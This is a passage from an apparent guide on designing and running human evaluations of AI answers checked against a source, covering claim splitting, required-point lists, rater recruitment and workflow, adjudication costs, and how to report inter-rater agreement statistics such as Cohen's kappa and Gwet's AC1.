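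When Amatya and colleagues used a filter to stop counting irrelevant claims as supported, scores fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on other factual requests, excluding one system that gave one-word answers. The true effect is probably smaller. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, and among the claims they agreed on, they confirmed only 55% of those the filter had labelled irrelevant.

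Zhao and colleagues left out such a filter because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in their answers. They used a stronger model, which may have produced less filler. If a rubric has a separate item for irrelevant content, raters can record padding there, but the padding still inflates the share of supported claims, so that share should not be interpreted on its own.

There is no agreed definition of a single claim. According to *Molecular Facts* (2024), "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986" could be one claim or three, one each for the medal, the event and the year.

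How an answer is split into claims can change its score a great deal. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. The sentence is half right if it is split into four claims (that he was French, a mathematician, a philosopher and a food critic), but entirely wrong if it is split into "Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic".

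Wanner and colleagues used six methods to split the same biographies into claims. After they discarded claims that the biographies did not make, the average number left per biography ranged from 20 to 42 depending on the method, and the factual accuracy score varied too. Some methods produced claims that each repeated the previous one and added a detail, so a single error could count several times.

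Even a single method can split the same text into different claims from one run to the next. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. A slightly different list may still lead to the same score, but a developer who sees a small improvement between two versions of a model can't tell whether the answers improved or the split changed.

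Splitting an answer into separate claims can also change its meaning. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that this could turn a false statement into a true one, so the answer would get credit for an error.

A team that wants marks per claim should split each answer into a list of claims once, have a person check the list against the answer, and give every rater the same list. Raters who each make their own list can't compare their marks claim by claim. Splitting at punctuation and conjunctions, as in the *LONGEVAL* experiment, is cruder but gives the same units every time.

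### Lists of required points

The lists of required points described in the section on helpfulness also avoid the problem of splitting answers into claims inconsistently. The points come from the question and stay the same for every system, so raters only mark each one as present or absent.

*The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) traces this method to the 2003 question-answering task at TREC, a series of shared tests for search systems. Assessors wrote short points called nuggets and labeled each one "vital" if a good answer had to contain it, or "okay" if it was good to have.

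TREC still uses the distinction. In the 2025 test, a language model labelled each point as fully, partially or not supported by the answer, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026). The main score counts only vital points that the answer fully supports.

People can also do this matching. For *Conversational Gold* (2025), crowdworkers judged 1,356 pairs of one answer and one point, choosing yes or no for each.

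The best evidence on agreement comes from *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote points from reference summaries, and crowdworkers marked whether summaries by 28 systems contained them. The crowdworkers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.75. Agreement averaged 0.66 and 0.49 in two earlier collections of crowdworkers' judgements, but the collection that averaged 0.66 also used points of this kind (content units), so the form of the task explains only part of the difference.

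Writing the list of points is still subjective, as Liu and colleagues concede. They argue that this doesn't bias a comparison, because graders use the same list for every system. That is true only if the list doesn't favour one system over another. For example, a list that requires renewal details would favour a library assistant that tends to mention renewal.

Lists favour longer answers, which have more chances to include each point, whereas the strict mark favours shorter ones. Liu and colleagues therefore also calculated a score that penalises summaries longer than the reference. With this penalty, a system called GSum saw its lead over BART, which wrote shorter summaries, fall from 5.6 points to 2.5. A rubric that marks irrelevant content can report padding separately, without changing the coverage score.

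The main limit of a required-point list is that raters check nothing outside it. An answer could cover every point and add three false statements without losing a mark. The list works as a measure of helpfulness but can't replace the correctness item.

### Scoring the library answer

The table shows each method's score for the library answer and for a variant that gives the correct maximum (£5) but the wrong founding date (1912). The required points are the loan period, the daily charge and the maximum, and here a point counts only if the answer gets it right.

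| Method | Original: £10 maximum, founded 1902 | Variant: £5 maximum, founded 1912 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict mark: no contradiction | Fails | Fails |
| Tolerant mark: no contradiction that would mislead the member | Fails | Passes |
| Sentences the source fully supports | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Claims the source supports | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Required points given correctly | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The variant is clearly better for somebody with a book at home. Only the tolerant mark and the required points show this, because someone decided beforehand what matters to that person. Both answers get the same score when marked by sentence or by claim, though a developer can see from the individual marks which statement is wrong.

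The claim score also combines the contradiction in the original with the out-of-context remark, so raters who mark claims should still record the two faults separately.

For answers of up to about ten claims, one strict correctness mark with a follow-up question about harm is probably enough. For longer answers, raters should mark correctness and out-of-context content sentence by sentence, or claim by claim if sentences contain several claims. The team can still work out the strict mark from these marks, and should report the average number of claims or sentences per answer beside it, so that readers don't mistake a difference in length for a difference in accuracy. Raters can best judge helpfulness on the whole answer, with a list of required points where the questions are fixed. For irrelevant content, they should read the whole answer before applying the deletion test to each sentence.

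## Choosing raters and organising their work

Raters often miss errors like the £10 maximum in the library answer, even when the rubric items are clear. How many they miss depends on who they are, how much time they have and what the team asks them to record.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether an answer's style affects which errors people find. They gave five language models hidden instructions to write assertively, cautiously, in complex language or in simple language, and collected outputs in the default style as well. Crowdworkers marked 1,500 outputs yes or no for seven kinds of error. For relevance, they judged whether the output went off topic or included irrelevant information. For factuality, they judged whether anything was false, and were told to check on Wikipedia or Google. For inconsistency, they judged whether the output misrepresented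 information in the request, which often contained the text to be summarised.

The researchers themselves marked 300 outputs for each kind of error to estimate the true rates. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Request misrepresented: crowdworkers | Request misrepresented: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
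| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors in assertive outputs than in cautious ones, while the researchers found the reverse. The researchers' error rates come from about 60 outputs per style, so the differences between styles are uncertain, but the crowdworkers reported far fewer errors than the researchers in nearly every row.

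Complex wording did not have the same effect. The crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex outputs as in simple ones, and the researchers found somewhat fewer. But it did seem to hide repetition, which crowdworkers reported in 3.2% of complex outputs and the researchers in 15.2%. Neither kind of wording significantly changed the crowdworkers' relevance marks.

Haste probably contributed to the missed errors. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 per pair of outputs, and median pay was above £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent under three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that human annotators matched the reference verdicts on long factual answers less often than model judges with fact-checking tools did. It also suggests time limits and fatigue as reasons.

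### Subject experts or trained lay raters

Training in the task can matter more than knowledge of the subject. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had people judge whether short texts, mostly on general subjects, were consistent with a source. Three crowdworkers with minimal screening and no special training marked each of 400 examples, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.07, barely better than chance. Two members of the research team, who knew the guidelines well, reached 0.49 before discussing their marks. The team members marked 222 examples that were probably harder, because language models had disagreed with the original labels on them.

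Subject experts can also miss a lot. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in long research reports. The specialists had posed the research questions themselves, in fields where they had published, and picked the reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists knew their full pay depended on passing such tests. They judged only 60.8% of these test claims correctly. About four in five of the test claims contained a planted error, so many of their mistakes were probably failures to spot one.

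That task was harder than checking an answer against one document, because the specialists had to search the scientific literature. The result is still a reason to test experts as well as lay raters. *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024) describes a practical test. The researchers recruited people with degrees in seven subjects, gave them a trial of ten questions with two answers each, and kept three people per subject after reviewing their work.

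Trained lay raters are a sensible choice for sources written for the public, such as the library page. A medical guideline or a contract needs a rater who can tell whether two technical phrases mean the same thing. If experts are scarce, they can write the required points and the list of background facts, and lay raters can do the grading and send the experts any claims they don't understand.

### What crowdsourcing can do

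In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) tested how well crowdworkers judge answers of about 250 words written from retrieved passages (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). They recruited 420 people, and five of them compared each of 1,352 pairs of answers on seven qualities, including coverage, coherence and how well the answer addressed the query. This produced 47,320 judgements at about $0.06 each, or $0.30 for a verdict combining five people's judgements. The total cost was $3,673, including pilots and fees.

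Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged only 0.19. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate each worker's competence and removed roughly the lowest quarter, which raised alpha to 0.41. Some of that rise is automatic, because the model estimates competence from the agreement between workers' judgements. In a smaller test, workers rated single answers on four-level scales, and alpha was only 0.21 even after the same filtering.

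Gienapp and colleagues conclude that crowdsourcing can be reliable if the team controls for workers' competence. But they left out factual correctness and consistency with the sources, because judging those takes a detailed comparison of texts. Their workers spent about 100 seconds on each pair of answers, hardly enough time to read a source as well. The study therefore supports using crowdworkers to choose the clearer or fuller of two answers, but it provides no evidence that they can reliably answer the correctness and out-of-context items.

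In the study, agreement was almost the same in the first and second halves of questionnaires that took 25 minutes on average. Fatigue therefore seems unlikely to be a problem in sessions of about that length, though checking answers against a source text is more tiring.

### One rater, two or three

Adding raters helps most if the rule for combining their marks suits the kind of mistake they make. Suppose each rater notices a contradiction 70% of the time, wrongly reports a contradiction in 5% of sound answers, and makes mistakes independently of the others.

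| Raters and rule | Real contradictions reported | Sound answers wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 70% | 5% |
| Three raters, majority decides | 78% | 1% |
| Two raters, either can report | 91% | 10% |
| Three raters, any one can report | 97% | 14% |

A majority vote removes nearly all the false reports but recovers few of the missed errors. If missed errors are the bigger problem, it is better to have another person check every contradiction that any rater reports. This check is quick if the rater has copied out the two conflicting lines.

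In practice, using several raters helps less than the table suggests, because raters tend to miss the same errors. A confident tone that misleads one rater may mislead all three. Two raters and a checker are a good default for a four-item rubric. One rater can be enough for comparing early versions of a system, as long as a second rater marks a sample.

### What raters see

Raters should see the exact text the model received, displayed beside the answer with a search box. If the model received five passages from a 60-page manual, a rater with the whole manual might accept claims that those passages don't support. The team should also save a copy of the source, because a web page can change between raters' visits.

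Raters should read a short source in full before they start marking. Searching for a matching line is faster, but a rater who finds "You can renew a book online once" may stop there and miss an exception for reserved books. Raters who rely on highlighted passages run the same risk. If a source is too long to reread for every answer, one rater can read it once and mark all the answers based on it in the same session.

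It is best not to show raters a reference answer while they check the source, because it may contain mistakes and raters may treat a difference from it as an error. A human-written answer is not necessarily better, either. In Gienapp and colleagues' study, grades for overall quality, derived from crowdworkers' choices on a scale from 1 to 6, averaged 2.8 for human-written answers and 4.2 for GPT-4o's. A short list of required points, shown when raters reach the helpfulness item, gives them the useful content of a reference without its wording.

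The team should hide which system wrote each answer, remove any product names from the text and shuffle the answers. A rater who knows which version is new may expect it to be better. Raters also shouldn't see one another's marks, or a model judge's, until they have entered their own. Nahum and colleagues shuffled the examples they gave their experts and hid the original and model labels.

Style can influence raters even when the systems' names are hidden. The workers in Gienapp and colleagues' study preferred bulleted lists to essays and news-style answers, and a rater may come to recognise a system by its formatting. The team can give all answers the same font and citation format, but should keep each answer's lists and headings because the helpfulness item covers form. To test whether tone affects its raters, the team can put the same error in an assertive and a cautious version of an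 answer and give the versions to different people.

### Keeping the items apart

Raters let one quality affect their marks on another even when the descriptions are clear. Mangold and Hoffmann (2025), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of RAG Outputs*, developed a questionnaire with 12 five-point items and report that people struggled to keep strictly to the item descriptions. One rater marked answers down for factual errors on "topical correctness", an item that asked whether an answer matched what the user wanted to know. The same rater penalised mixed formatting styles although the description didn't call for it. Another item asked whether statements were "objectively true", which a rater pointed out could mean true to the document, true by common sense or true after a web search.

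In this very small study, two raters judged four answers, taking about 2.5 hours each, and one of them could see a language model's ratings. Their intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, was 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.91. Mangold and Hoffmann warn against generalising from the numbers and recommend at least two raters. The examples are still useful because the first shows the same confusion between correctness and helpfulness that the £10 error can cause.

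The order of the items can reduce the damage. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, propose a sequence for comparing two answers that rest on a source: first whether a refusal is justified, then faithfulness to the source, then completeness, then conciseness. They designed it as an order of priority for choosing the better answer, but it also works as a marking order:

1. Read the question and the source, then the whole answer once.
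2. Check each statement against the source and mark correctness and out-of-context content.
3. Look at the required points and mark helpfulness.
4. Reread the answer and mark irrelevant content.

A rater who checks the source first doesn't start looking for errors just after declaring the answer helpful. But an error found in step 2 can lower the helpfulness mark in step 3. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that people who had checked for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely.

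Even so, this order seems safer, because the team can detect the resulting mistake. If a rater marks the library answer unhelpful, the team can tell from the form whether a required point is missing or the rater has counted the £10 twice, whereas the form has no record of a contradiction that the rater never noticed. None of these studies compared the two orders directly, so a team with time to spare could try both in its pilot.

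### Evidence for each fault

Asking raters for evidence makes them look for the fault and lets other people check it. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators checked claims from language models' answers against web pages. For each supported or refuted claim, they normally recorded the page address and copied out the passage they had relied on. If a claim was false, they also marked the shortest stretch of text that could be rewritten to make it true. In the library answer, they would mark only "£10".

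Each of the four items needs its own kind of evidence, and something different overturns each fault.

| Reported fault | What the rater copies out | What overturns the report |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The words in the answer and the conflicting line in the source | Both can be true |
| Out-of-context statement | The words in the answer | A passage that supports or contradicts them |
| Missing required point | The point from the list | Words in the answer that cover it |
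| Irrelevant sentence | The sentence | Something the asker would lose without it |

A rater who reports a statement as out of context has no passage to quote as evidence, so the report depends on how well they searched the source. If a second rater finds a passage that supports the statement, the report is wrong. A passage that contradicts the statement makes it a fault under the correctness item instead.

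### Settling disagreements

Niwa and colleagues combined three annotators' labels for each claim by giving priority to evidence. If one annotator found that a page supported or refuted a claim and the other two found too little information, the researchers used the first annotator's label. If annotators disagreed about whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim, the majority decided. These rules settled 98% of the factuality labels, and two additional annotators discussed the rest.

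The same principle works for a fixed source, but an adjudicator should check the evidence before it is used to overrule anyone, because a single rater can misread a line. The adjudicator sees both sets of marks and the copied text, but not the names of the raters or the system. Reading two lines is enough to settle the £10 error. Disputes about relevance take longer, and if they recur, the next version of the rubric probably needs a new ruling.

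Raters can also discuss their disagreements. In Nahum and colleagues' study, agreement between two experts rose from 76% to 93% after they did so. The increase reflects the disputes they resolved, so the team should keep the original marks to measure how consistently two people apply the guidelines.

Showing people an opposing verdict with reasons can correct many errors. In the DeepFact study, the specialists went back to claims on which a language model disagreed with them and read the model's evidence. Over three such rounds, with increasingly capable models, their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. Specialists switched to the right verdict in 80% of cases where they were wrong and the model was right, but they gave up the right verdict in 17% of cases where they were right and the model was wrong. Errors that the specialist and the model shared remained uncorrected.

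A team could use a model this way after its raters have entered independent marks, with the adjudicator checking whatever the model finds. Errors that both the raters and the model miss will remain. Reviewing disputes also takes less time than the first round of marking. Huang and colleagues report that the three later rounds together took about a third of the specialists' total time, because fewer claims were in dispute each time.

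### An illustrative budget for 200 answers

In recent work by Niwa and colleagues, three annotators verified each claim from scratch, with up to ten web pages to consult. Each judgement took about three minutes and cost about $2.50, so each claim cost about $7.50. The full set of 1,952 claims took 294 hours and cost $14,632, or about $50 an hour. At $7.50 per claim, checking 200 answers with ten claims each would cost about $15,000.

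Checking answers against one supplied source should take less time. The budget below is illustrative, and a team should replace its assumptions with times from its own pilot. It assumes that each answer has 300 words, about ten claims and its own 1,200-word source, and that raters read 200 words a minute and go through each answer twice.

| Work | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First rater reads the sources | 6 minutes per answer | 20 |
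| First rater reads the answers | 3 minutes per answer | 10 |
| First rater marks and copies evidence | 9 minutes per answer | 30 |
| Second rater does the same | 18 minutes per answer | 60 |
| Adjudicator settles disputes | 70 answers, 10 minutes each | 12 |
| Both raters do the pilot | 20 answers and a two-hour discussion | 16 |
| Both raters mark extra answers with known faults | 10 answers | 6 |
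| Total | | 154 |

The figure of 70 disputed answers comes from assuming that the raters agree on 90% of marks for each item and that disagreements on different items are independent. They would then disagree on at least one item in about a third of the answers. At $50 an hour, the total is $7,700, or $38.50 per answer. Writing the rubric and the lists of required points would cost extra.

If the 200 answers come from four systems answering the same 50 questions, each rater can read a source once and then mark its four answers in random order. That saves 30 hours, or $1,500. Having the second rater mark only 50 answers saves about 54 hours, or $2,700. But at the detection rates assumed earlier, the first rater would miss 30% of the contradictions in the other 150 answers, while two raters would together miss 9%.

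## Measuring whether raters agree

When two raters have marked the same answers independently, the team can count how often their marks match. It should use the marks from before any discussion. It should also count matches for each rubric item separately, because raters who agree about contradictions may not agree about helpfulness.

### Formulas for two raters and a yes-or-no item

Suppose both raters say yes to *a* of *n* answers and both say no to *d*. The first rater alone says yes to *b* answers, and the second alone says yes to *c*. Raw agreement is the share of answers on which their marks match:

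*A* = (*a* + *d*) / *n*

Raw agreement can be high even if nobody reads the answers. Two raters who each say yes to a random 95% of answers will agree on about 90.5% of them. Chance-corrected measures therefore estimate the agreement that chance would produce, *E*, and calculate how far the raters got from there towards perfect agreement:

(*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the raters agreed as often as chance would predict, and a negative number means they agreed less often than that. The measures differ only in *E*. In the table, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of answers each rater marks yes, and *p* is their average.

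| Measure | Chance agreement *E* |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) |
| Fleiss' kappa | *p*² + (1 − *p*)² |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 2*n*/(2*n* − 1) |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2*p*(1 − *p*) |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 1/2 |

Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's own rate of yes marks, while Fleiss' kappa uses the average rate and also works for three or more raters. If one rater says yes to 80% of answers and the other to 60%, chance agreement is 56% by Cohen's formula and 58% by Fleiss'. Krippendorff's alpha also uses the average rate, with a correction for small samples. According to *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), its main advantage is that it can handle missing marks and several types of scale.

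*High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that the chance agreement estimated by AC1 cannot exceed 0.5. For a yes-or-no item, this estimate equals one minus the corresponding estimate in Fleiss' kappa. As the marks become more one-sided, estimated chance agreement therefore rises towards 1 in Fleiss' kappa and falls towards 0 in AC1.

The prevalence-adjusted kappa fixes chance agreement at 50%, as if both raters used yes and no equally often. The formula then reduces to 2*A* − 1, where *A* is the observed agreement. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) notes that it depends only on observed agreement, so it adds no information beyond raw agreement.

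Nobody can observe *E* directly. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that *E* follows from an assumption about how raters would have marked the answers without the agreement of interest. That assumption depends on which measure is chosen.

### Two tables with the same raw agreement

The choice matters most when nearly all the marks are the same. In the two invented samples below, raters marked 100 answers on the correctness item, where "yes" means that nothing in the answer contradicts the source.

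| | Lopsided sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say yes | 90 | 45 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both raters say no | 0 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the lopsided sample, each rater says yes to 95 answers, so chance agreement in Cohen's kappa is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The raters' actual agreement, 0.90, is slightly lower, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / 0.905, or about 0.89. In the balanced sample, chance agreement is 0.5 under both formulas, and both coefficients are 0.80. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha match Cohen's kappa to two decimal places in both samples.

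Statisticians call the low kappa in the lopsided sample the prevalence problem, or the kappa paradox. Many researchers respond by treating kappa as faulty and reporting AC1. But the raters in the lopsided sample never agreed on a single contradiction, and at least three explanations fit their marks:

- All 100 answers are sound, and each rater reported five contradictions that aren't there.
- Ten answers contain contradictions, and each rater found five of them and missed the five that the other found.
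- Some reports are right and some are wrong, and the 90 answers that both raters passed include contradictions that neither noticed.

The system's true error rate is zero in the first case and 10% in the second. The team can't tell which case it has from a kappa of −0.05 or an AC1 of 0.89. Reading the ten disputed answers would distinguish the first case from the second.

### Why good systems produce lopsided samples

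When a system rarely contradicts its source, raters have few contradictions to agree on. The table below shows how this affects agreement between two raters of constant skill. As in the earlier example on combining marks, each rater notices 70% of contradictions and wrongly reports a contradiction in 5% of sound answers, independently of the other. The last column is the share of one rater's contradiction reports that the other also made.

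| Answers with a contradiction | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 0.45 | 0.52 | 66% |
| 20% | 84% | 0.46 | 0.77 | 56% |
| 5% | 89% | 0.27 | 0.87 | 33% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 19% |

As the system improves, raw agreement and AC1 rise because these raters find sound answers easier to mark. Kappa eventually falls because false reports of errors start to outnumber real ones. A team comparing this year's scores with last year's could therefore wrongly conclude that its raters had become worse if it used kappa, or better if it used AC1.

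AC1 can be high even when one rater does no work. Suppose a careful rater reports contradictions in 5 of 100 answers, and a second rater passes every answer without opening the source. AC1 is 0.95. Cohen's kappa gives a better warning here because it is exactly 0, as it always is when one rater gives every answer the same mark and the other doesn't.

There is still a case for AC1. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, and the researchers who ran them recommend it for small samples with lopsided marks. It also cites Vach and Gerke (2023), who object that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model instead of repairing the estimate. Their objection seems right for this rubric, because a more stable number is useful only if it measures what the team wants to know. For a correctness item, that is mainly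 whether raters can find contradictions.

### Near-zero kappas in recent studies

In *MARCH*, Park, Baek and colleagues (2025) built a set of ambiguous questions whose answers require several linked facts, and had people check 60 examples. For one item, raters judged whether the long answer contained the short answers it was meant to combine. Average agreement was 98.9%, but Fleiss' kappa was −0.006. These figures are consistent with three raters marking each example and giving only one "no" in 180 marks. Park and colleagues reasonably attribute the low kappa to the prevalence effect, but the marks offer almost no evidence that the raters would have recognised a bad long answer.

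Two other items in the same study had the same raw agreement, 97.8%, but kappas of 0.589 and 0.907. The lower kappa is for the item asking whether the question was ambiguous in the way its label claimed. Its figures are consistent with all three raters rejecting one question and splitting on two others. Without the question they all rejected, kappa would have been about −0.01, so one question out of 60 made the difference between a respectable kappa and one that looks terrible. The paper's main text also gives a kappa of 0.95 for what appears to be the long-answer item, so these numbers are better evidence of how kappa behaves than of how well the raters agreed.

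In *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*, Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025) had language models assemble stories, called Frankentexts, mostly from passages copied out of books. Three raters judged 30 of them. When asked whether a story was relevant to its prompt, they answered yes 92% of the time, with a reported agreement of 0.922 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.040. These figures work out to 23 stories that all three raters called relevant, 7 on which they split, and none that all three called irrelevant, so, as in the lopsided sample, the raters never all agreed on a fault.

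Pham and colleagues attribute their low kappas to skewed marks, but skew cannot explain the result for the item on whether a story seemed to be written by a person or by AI. Marks split 61% to 39%, and kappa was −0.075. Pairs of raters agreed about 49% of the time, compared with the 52% expected by chance. The paper's own agreement figure, 0.744, obscures this because it appears to be the share of marks that match the majority, which can't fall below 0.667 with three raters and two options.

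The prevalence-adjusted kappa has the same weakness as AC1. In *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026), three raters judged 99 excerpts from cyberbullying dialogues, some by teenagers in a role-play and others by language models. For the yes-or-no item on whether an excerpt contained cyberbullying, Fleiss' kappa was 0.509 and the adjusted kappa 0.704. The other three items used a scale from 1 to 5:

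| Item | Fleiss' kappa | Adjusted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the scenario | 0.012 | 0.917 |
| Plausible behaviour for each role | 0.073 | 0.787 |
| Realistic exchange between teenagers | −0.030 | 0.861 |

Average scores on these three items ranged from 3.94 to 4.94, so most marks were near the top. The adjusted kappas show that raters gave similar, high scores, but the unadjusted kappas show that they hardly agreed on which excerpts deserved more or less than usual. The unadjusted kappas matter more to anyone who wants to use the scores to tell excerpts apart.

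A published kappa of zero also needs checking. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, though raters agreed in 13 of 14 cases on one and in all 14 on the other. If every mark in a sample is the same, chance agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. Kappa is then undefined, and a printed 0.00 is probably a software default.

### What to report

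For each item, the team should publish the four counts *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Anyone can calculate every measure above from them. It should also give agreement on yes and agreement on no separately:

Agreement on yes = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

Agreement on no = 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*)

These figures are 95% and 0% in the lopsided sample, and both are 90% in the balanced one. They show the difference between the samples without any assumption about chance. Agreement on the rarer mark is often calculated from only a few answers, so the team should report the number of those marks beside it.

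A full table also shows which way the disagreements go. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) includes one for a model judge that marked 100 chatbot answers as factually accurate or not. The judge and the reference labels agreed that 70 answers were accurate and 17 were inaccurate, which gives 92% agreement on yes and 72% on no. In 11 of the 13 disagreements, the judge said yes and the reference label was no. The judge was therefore lenient, which the overall kappa of 0.642 doesn't show.

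A team that also reports a chance-corrected measure should choose it before marking starts, because a team that calculates five can easily publish the most flattering. Comparison with earlier work is easiest with Cohen's kappa for two raters or Krippendorff's alpha for more. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports exact agreement beside both, which is a good precedent because lopsided labels are common in safety tests. James also recommends confidence intervals, which would have shown readers how much the *MARCH* kappas depended on one or two examples.

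None of this helps if the sample contains too few faults. The best remedy is to shuffle answers with known faults in among the real ones. Suppose the raters of the lopsided sample also mark 20 answers with planted contradictions. Both catch the same 16, each catches one that the other misses, and both miss two. Each rater has found 17 out of 20, or 85%, which is direct evidence that they can recognise a contradiction. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 95%, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

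The planted answers need their own table. Adding them to the other 100 would raise Cohen's kappa from −0.05 to 0.67, even though raw agreement would stay at 90% and the raters would be no better. A team could get almost any kappa it liked by changing the number of planted faults.

### Coefficients for different scales

A kappa for a yes-or-no item may not measure the same thing as a kappa for a graded scale, though people often compare the two. Rao and Callison-Burch's test set of 100 chatbot conversations has both kinds of item. A language model wrote the conversations and the reference labels, and a second annotation pass covered 50 of the conversations. Agreement between the two sets of labels was 0.622 for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no item, and 0.777 for helpfulness, which has four levels.

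The higher kappa for helpfulness doesn't show that helpfulness is easier to judge, because the two kappas are calculated differently. The 0.622 is unweighted, so every disagreement counts in full. The 0.777 uses quadratic weights, which count each disagreement in proportion to the square of its distance. On four levels, a one-step disagreement therefore counts one-ninth as much as a three-step one. A yes-or-no item has only two possible answers, so weights can't give partial credit for a close one.

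Weighting can change kappa a lot. Rao and Callison-Burch also compared a model judge's helpfulness marks with the reference labels on all 100 conversations. The quadratic kappa was 0.625, close to the judge's 0.642 for factual accuracy. But the judge's mark matched the reference label for only 38 answers, and the unweighted kappa from the same table is about 0.21. Merging the levels into a lower half and an upper half gives a kappa of about 0.54.

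All three figures are calculated from the same marks. The unweighted figure is too strict to compare with one for a yes-or-no item, because exact agreement is harder to reach with four levels than with two. The merged figure depends on which levels are merged. Rao and Callison-Burch themselves warn against ranking types of item by these coefficients. A fair comparison would have raters judge the same quality in the same answers and would use the same measure of agreement, as in the experiments that directly compare scales.

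Verbal labels make the problem worse. In Landis and Koch's popular set of bands, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the bands were arbitrary. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians' diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so their agreement was "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying these bands to AC1.

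### Agreement and validity

Raters agree when they give the same marks, but those marks may not be valid, meaning they may not measure what the team intended. For example, if both raters overlook the £10 maximum in the library answer, they will give the same wrong mark.

High agreement between raters doesn't imply that an evaluation is valid, although Kazemi and colleagues write that their high adjusted kappas support the validity of theirs. Three raters could all give high marks for realism because none of them knows how teenagers write to each other. As Rao and Callison-Burch put it, "consistency cannot establish construct validity."

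Raters who share a background or a set of instructions are likely to make the same mistakes. For example, Rashkin and colleagues' trained raters were more lenient than the experts on vague answers, and two *COBIAS* raters from the same field agreed well on a vague item.

Planted faults can reveal mistakes that raters share, as well as measure each rater's skill. In the example with 20 planted contradictions, each rater missed 15%. If their misses were independent, they would have an average of 0.45 misses in common (0.15 × 0.15 × 20), but they both missed the same two. The numbers are too small to prove anything, but the team should look at what those two contradictions have in common, such as a confident tone or a conflicting line far down the source.

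As a second check, an expert can re-mark a random sample of the answers that both raters passed. These answers never reach an adjudicator, so mistakes that both raters made would otherwise go unnoticed. If the expert finds no contradictions in 30 answers, the true share with a contradiction could still be as high as about 10%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the sample size. If the expert finds none in 100, that limit falls to about 3%.

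An expert in the subject may be the wrong judge of helpfulness. The better check is to have people who need the information use the answer. For example, library members could use it to work out what they would owe on a late book.

### Careless disagreement and real differences of view

Low agreement on correctness usually means someone made a mistake or a rule is missing. But two careful raters can fully understand the answer and the rubric and still disagree about helpfulness, as the raters in the news study did over missing information. James warns against treating all disagreement as noise, because some of it is legitimate variation in judgement.

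The counts in the table can show whether one rater is stricter than the other. Suppose one rater calls 80 of 100 answers helpful, the other calls 60 helpful, and they disagree on 30. The first rater alone says yes to 25 of those 30, and the second alone to 5. Two equally strict raters would split at least that unevenly only about three times in 10,000. Random slips are therefore an unlikely explanation, and the second rater is probably applying a higher standard.

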